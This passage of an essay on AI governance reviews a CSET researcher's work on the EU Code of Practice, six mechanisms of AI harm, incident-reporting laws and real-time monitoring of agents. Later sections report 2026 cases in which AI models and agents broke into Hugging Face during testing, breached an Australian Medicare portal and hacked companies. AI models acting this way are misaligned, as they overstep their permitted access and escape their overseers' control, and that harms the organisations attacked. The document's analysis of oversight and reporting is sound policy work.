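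Hoffmann's evidence supports the comparison with industry practice well. Whether safety improves also depends on how strict the limits are, and a company that sets its own can make them lenient. Outsiders might not notice, because companies need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and even then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Hoffmann herself criticised this weakness.

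She was undecided whether the Code would become a global standard. Training a model of this size costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for Europe, so changes made for the EU could benefit users everywhere. But companies may comply with the Act in their own way, and Meta had already refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) expressed more confidence that the Code would be valuable for global governance. The list of signatories partly supports both views. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and the major Chinese developers did not sign.

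The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for the Code because OpenAI had signed it and the incident involved both loss of control and a cyberattack. The break-in hardly proves that the Code failed, since it happened during the kind of testing the Code asks for. But the full assessment Hoffmann describes is tied to deployment decisions, and a model can evidently do damage before anyone has decided to deploy it.

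### The Paris summit and Europe's change of strategy

Earlier in 2025, Hoffmann wrote two op-eds on the politics of AI regulation with colleagues at CSET. The first, with Mina Narayanan and Owen J. Daniels, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 6 February, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. They asked whether the summit would produce a unified approach to AI governance or be "just another conference". The summit's aim was a shared and effective governance framework, according to CSET's *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach* (2025).

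The summit did not achieve that. SFU's *The Paris AI Summit* (2025) notes that China and India signed the concluding document, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described "deep fractures" and suggested that governments might make more progress by concentrating on security risks. Some governments have since tried working in a smaller group. Uuk reports that by October 2026 the EU was backing a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

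Hoffmann and Daniels published the second op-ed, "Out of Balance", in Tech Policy Press on 10 March. According to CSET, it deals with the EU's changing role in global AI policy and the possible consequences of its shifting stance on regulation. The shift was already visible in February, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised some of the rules on compensation for harm caused by AI. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the codes of practice would mostly "help and support" AI companies.

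The best case for lighter European rules can draw on Hoffmann's own work. She and Nurski asked for legal clarity in 2021. By her account in 2024, the high-risk rules were due to take effect before the standards that would explain them. Small companies would have had to pay for compliance without knowing what it required, while large ones could afford lawyers to work out the likely requirements. On this view, the postponement corrects a mistake in the timetable without changing the protections.

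Supporters of lighter rules can also argue that people keep some protection without new EU legislation. The lawyer Peter Craddock told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that victims of discrimination by an AI system still have recourse under national law, and that the outcomes usually don't differ much between countries. Sifted reports that the industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the directive's withdrawal and said several member states and members of the Parliament had shared its concerns. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick argued in August 2026 that the Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content responds to a threat that never really materialised and burdens people who use the tools properly.

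The argument about missing standards is strong, but it only justifies a delay. It gives no reason to drop the liability directive, and a critic quoted by Sifted warned that doing so would leave European start-ups with 27 different national systems. That is a problem for anyone who wants simpler rules. The question returned in October 2026, when Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

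Lighter rules would probably also do little for European competitiveness. Farrell (2025) argues in *Can the EU's Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership?* that relaxing the rules for large GPAI developers would deepen Europe's dependence on American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends more public investment, better digital infrastructure and clearer rules. The Omnibus also doesn't supply the finance and skills that Hoffmann and Nurski found lacking. But their survey evidence was about AI adoption, so it can't show how much the GPAI rules hold back the few European companies that build such models.

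## The 2025 report on how AI causes harm, and her role since

At Bruegel in 2021, Hoffmann and Mariniello had complained that the draft AI Act did not explain how risks turn into harm. Hoffmann took up that question in her last major report as a CSET research fellow, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which she wrote alone and published in October 2025. By then the AIID held more than 1,200 incidents, including 279 added since the start of the year. She thought the increase suggested that efforts to prevent harm were falling short, partly because people knew too little about how harm happens in practice.

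### Six mechanisms

Hoffmann first studied the more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated, tracing the events that linked the deployment of an AI system to the harm in each. Six patterns recurred, and these became her mechanisms. But CSET had not picked the incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, so she then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still applied.

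In harm by design, misuse and attacks, someone intends the harm. In AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm, nobody does.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example | Remedies she discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create fake nude images of real people | Bans, or strict limits and oversight where society accepts the harm, as in defence |
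| AI misuse | A user causes harm on purpose, against the developer's intentions | Forum users faked celebrities' voices to spread hateful speech | Safeguards, restricted access, red teaming |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes the system leak data, misbehave or stop working | Users got round a chatbot's safeguards | Backup checks, so that one compromised part does not bring down the whole |
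| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output | Faulty software in Arkansas cut disabled people's hours of home care | Testing, standards, and human review of complaints |
| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising a system miss its mistakes or cannot overrule it | Doctors relied on an opioid risk score for fear of losing their licences | Better interfaces, and research on cognitive bias |
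| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in an unsuitable setting | Gunshot detectors in Chicago kept police from emergency calls | Impact assessments before adoption |

The main reason to separate the mechanisms is that different people have to act on each one. A ban can work against an app that exists to make fake nudes. A ban makes less sense for a general-purpose model that some users abuse, and a safeguard that stops such a model from writing phishing emails will probably block some honest emails too. Neither measure would have helped in Chicago, where the gunshot detectors roughly doubled the number of times police went out to reported shootings, so officers reached other emergencies later and made fewer arrests.

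The Arkansas case shows why Hoffmann wants people to be able to challenge a system's decisions. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated care for more than 19% of the people in the programme. They complained, but the state agency and the vendor found the error only after a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

The mechanisms often overlap. Real attackers, for example, usually want to bypass a model's safeguards so they can misuse it, although most attacks in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

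### The English tests and the Starbucks shifts

One of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight comes from the United Kingdom, where ETS ran an English test that people could use to qualify for a visa. In 2014 the BBC filmed organised cheating at two test centres, where stand-ins took the speaking test for the real candidates. ETS then used voice recognition software to look for voices that appeared on more than one recording, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings.

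Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid. According to Times Higher Education, ETS classed 58% of tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. That totals 97%, so the reviewers apparently cleared none of the recordings that the software had flagged. The government cancelled visas based on these results and began deporting people.

Hoffmann suggests that the likely causes are automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much) and anchoring bias (the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees). A reviewer who listens to one recording at a time cannot notice either bias. Anyone who looked at all the results together would have seen at once that 97% was implausible, but evidently nobody acted on the figure.

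Her account leaves out how much cheating there was. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* concluded that cheating was widespread, although some people may have been wrongly accused and unfairly removed from the country. BBC News' *Students 'may have been unfairly deported' over English test cheat claims* reports that there were 25 criminal convictions and that thousands of the accused later won the right to stay.

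An expert working for the National Union of Students thought the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the human listeners in up to 30%, while the Home Office's expert put the margin of error at 1%. The auditors also found thousands of suspects with low scores in the multiple-choice tests, which is odd if staff at the test centres were reading out the answers. The case is good evidence that the reviewers did not work as a check on the software, but much weaker evidence of how many people the software harmed.

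Reviewers can also fail for reasons that better training would not fix. Many American states require doctors to consult the program behind the opioid risk score, and in some, police can see the data without a warrant. Investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

Shift-scheduling software of the kind Hoffmann and Nurski had described in 2022 harmed Starbucks workers without malfunctioning. Their schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied so much that they could not count on a stable income. In the 2025 report, this is a case of integration harm, because the software did what Starbucks wanted but did not account for the workers' need for predictable hours.

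As in her 2021 paper with Mariniello, Hoffmann recommends an assessment before adoption that involves the people affected. Whether that would work depends on why the harm occurred. She thinks Starbucks probably didn't mean to cause hardship, and she treats all borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That rule is reasonable for an outsider who can't see how a company made its decision. But it means that integration harm covers both cases where companies never thought about their staff and cases where they foresaw the problem but went ahead to save money. An assessment would help companies that hadn't considered their staff, but those that had foreseen the problem would probably need a legal obligation to change their plans.

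### The distribution of incidents

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample. Hoffmann concludes that organisations keep using AI for tasks it cannot yet do reliably. Another 48 incidents involved either harm by design or misuse, but the available reports did not show which. When a fake nude appears online, for example, outsiders often can't tell whether it came from an app built for that purpose or from a general image generator. More than one mechanism can contribute to an incident, so the figures add up to more than 200.

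The category of AI failures is large partly because it is so broad. It covers fatal crashes involving driver assistance, wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches, and chatbots that threatened their users. Hoffmann does not report how often a second person would have sorted the incidents the same way. This matters most for the unintentional mechanisms, since the English tests could count as an AI failure, a failure of oversight, or both.

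The AIID also depends on press reports, so a random sample of its incidents is not a random sample of harm. Hoffmann thinks it may underrepresent integration harm compared with misuse as a result. Because of this sampling bias, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), another study of the AIID, compares similar incidents instead of relying on totals. Some harms never appear as incidents, and Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use, students who rely too much on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

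### Does harm depend on capability?

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. She uses this finding to criticize policies that rely on computing power to decide which models are dangerous, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. Many of her cases involve single-purpose systems, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Capability was not the deciding factor even with image generators, which had existed since about 2017. Incidents involving pornographic images surged only when easy-to-use apps became widely available.

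These cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, but they do not establish a weak correlation between capability and harm. Hoffmann does not calculate a correlation, which would require knowing how capable each system was and how much people used it. Suppose 10,000 single-purpose systems caused 100 incidents in a year and ten advanced models caused 20. The single-purpose systems would have caused more incidents in total, but each advanced model would have caused 200 times as many on average. If people used the advanced models far more, the comparison could change again.

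Incident counts also don't measure severity. Compute thresholds exist mainly because of harms that are rare but could be catastrophic, and a record of everyday harm is little help in estimating how likely those are. She also proposes using the mechanisms as a starting point for the risk modelling in the Code of Practice, but the same gap limits that use. The mechanisms could help a developer think about misuse in general, but none of her examples involves a biological weapon, one of the dangers the Code requires developers to assess.

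Hoffmann argues that harm depends more on the context in which people use AI, and on how they design, test and govern it. This is plausible and fits the Starbucks case well, but it rests on the same selected cases as her claim about capability, so it has the same weakness. There is a stronger case for her practical point that a government that regulates only the most powerful models will miss much of the harm already taking place. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* makes this point too, but concedes that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread through the economy and public administration.

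This began to change in 2026. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and a test by an outside lab in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Capability clearly matters for incidents like these, which shift-scheduling software could not have caused. But most of the reported break-ins exposed no personal data, so they are better evidence of rising risk than of harm on the scale of the English tests.

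They are also hard to place among the six mechanisms. The closest is AI failure, because the developers did not expect the behaviour, but the models succeeded at what they did and failed only in that it was the wrong thing to do. Hoffmann's chain of harm also starts with deployment, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. CSET's Helen Toner made a similar point about policy in Fortune, arguing that oversight must also cover advanced systems that companies use internally, according to CSET's *AI Governance* page.

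Other evidence from 2026 supports Hoffmann's doubts about compute. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. They argue that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and that regulators should look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates. The experiment is a problem for compute thresholds because it shows that dangerous abilities no longer require the largest models, but it isn't evidence that those abilities are unimportant.

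Hoffmann had already co-written Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) with 12 others, including researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities and institutes. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and civil society together. The paper recommends automated monitoring that can stop an agent or alert a person while the agent is still at work. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, on whether anyone can undo its actions, and on what its design allows it to do. An agent that transfers money needs more monitoring than one that drafts a CV. The paper acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

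The paper treats memory, planning and a free choice of tools as reasons for closer monitoring, so it gives capability more weight than Hoffmann's own report does. It also treats work in a test environment as reversible, which looks like a less safe assumption since the Hugging Face break-in. A more basic obstacle to monitoring is that the software frameworks behind today's agents do not consistently produce the records companies need for it, as a later Partnership on AI report found.

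### The case for mandatory reporting

Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory, and the 48 unresolved incidents are her best argument. Journalists usually can't find out which model was behind an incident, but a regulator could require the company to disclose it. Without that information, a government cannot know whether to act against people who build harmful systems or people who misuse ordinary ones. In their 2024 CSET paper, Dixon and Frase had already pointed out that the United States had no concerted policy for collecting reports of AI incidents.

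The United States still has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report break-ins by their own models, according to Fischer and Presta. The main rules come from the EU and three American states, and those below all apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, GPAI models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
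| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

So far, no break-in has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But it remains unclear whether the company had to report the attack. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

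Voluntary disclosure can produce detailed reports, but it lets companies decide when the victims and the authorities find out. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outsiders investigate it, and Anthropic published a report on similar incidents with its own models. But OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google disclosed the Gemini incident after nearly two months, when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

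Matias and Zhang warn that New York's reporting requirement gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there are no agreed standards for what a report should contain. They also want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to it after release.

Covering Hoffmann's cases would require an even wider reporting system. The state laws cover only developers of frontier models, so they would not have applied to ETS or Starbucks. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems is broader, but it does not start until December 2027 and applies only to serious incidents, which probably exclude irregular shifts. A company whose scheduling software works as planned may also not think it has anything to report. To learn about integration harm, governments would need to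 hear from workers and other affected people as well as from companies.

### Other reports and current role

Hoffmann also co-wrote two larger CSET studies in the autumn of 2025. She was fifth of seven authors on *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which combines more than 7,000 recommendations from 52 documents into a single framework for organisations that want to use AI. The framework has 258 recommendations on governance, safety, security, privacy, and incident detection and response.

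The framework saves organisations a great deal of reading but lacks details on how to carry out its recommendations. Crichton, Reddy and Ji added those details, without Hoffmann, in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* in April 2026. They acknowledge that their advice is still the same for every sector and use. Hoffmann's report on harm shows why that is a limitation, since a hospital and a warehouse may need different safeguards even if their software is equally reliable.

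The other study deals with open models, whose weights (the values a model learns in training) anyone can download. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers and found 258 that used open language models in ways that required access to the weights. For comparison, they examined 137 papers that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of use they identified, five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with others. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings, mostly require them. The eighth, prompting, does not, and it was almost the only way researchers used closed models.

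The study is useful evidence for the common claim that open models help research, because it shows what researchers do with them. It does not show how often researchers need the weights, because Miller and colleagues looked for papers that needed them and started with the most cited ones. They also did not weigh the benefits against the risk of misuse, which was outside the study's scope.

Hoffmann moved to non-resident status at CSET in October 2025, the month her report on harm appeared, and CSET's *Our Team* page still listed her in July 2026. Her CSET profile gives no other current post, and its newest item dates from November 2025. It is not publicly clear where she now mainly works or whether she has published anything in 2026.
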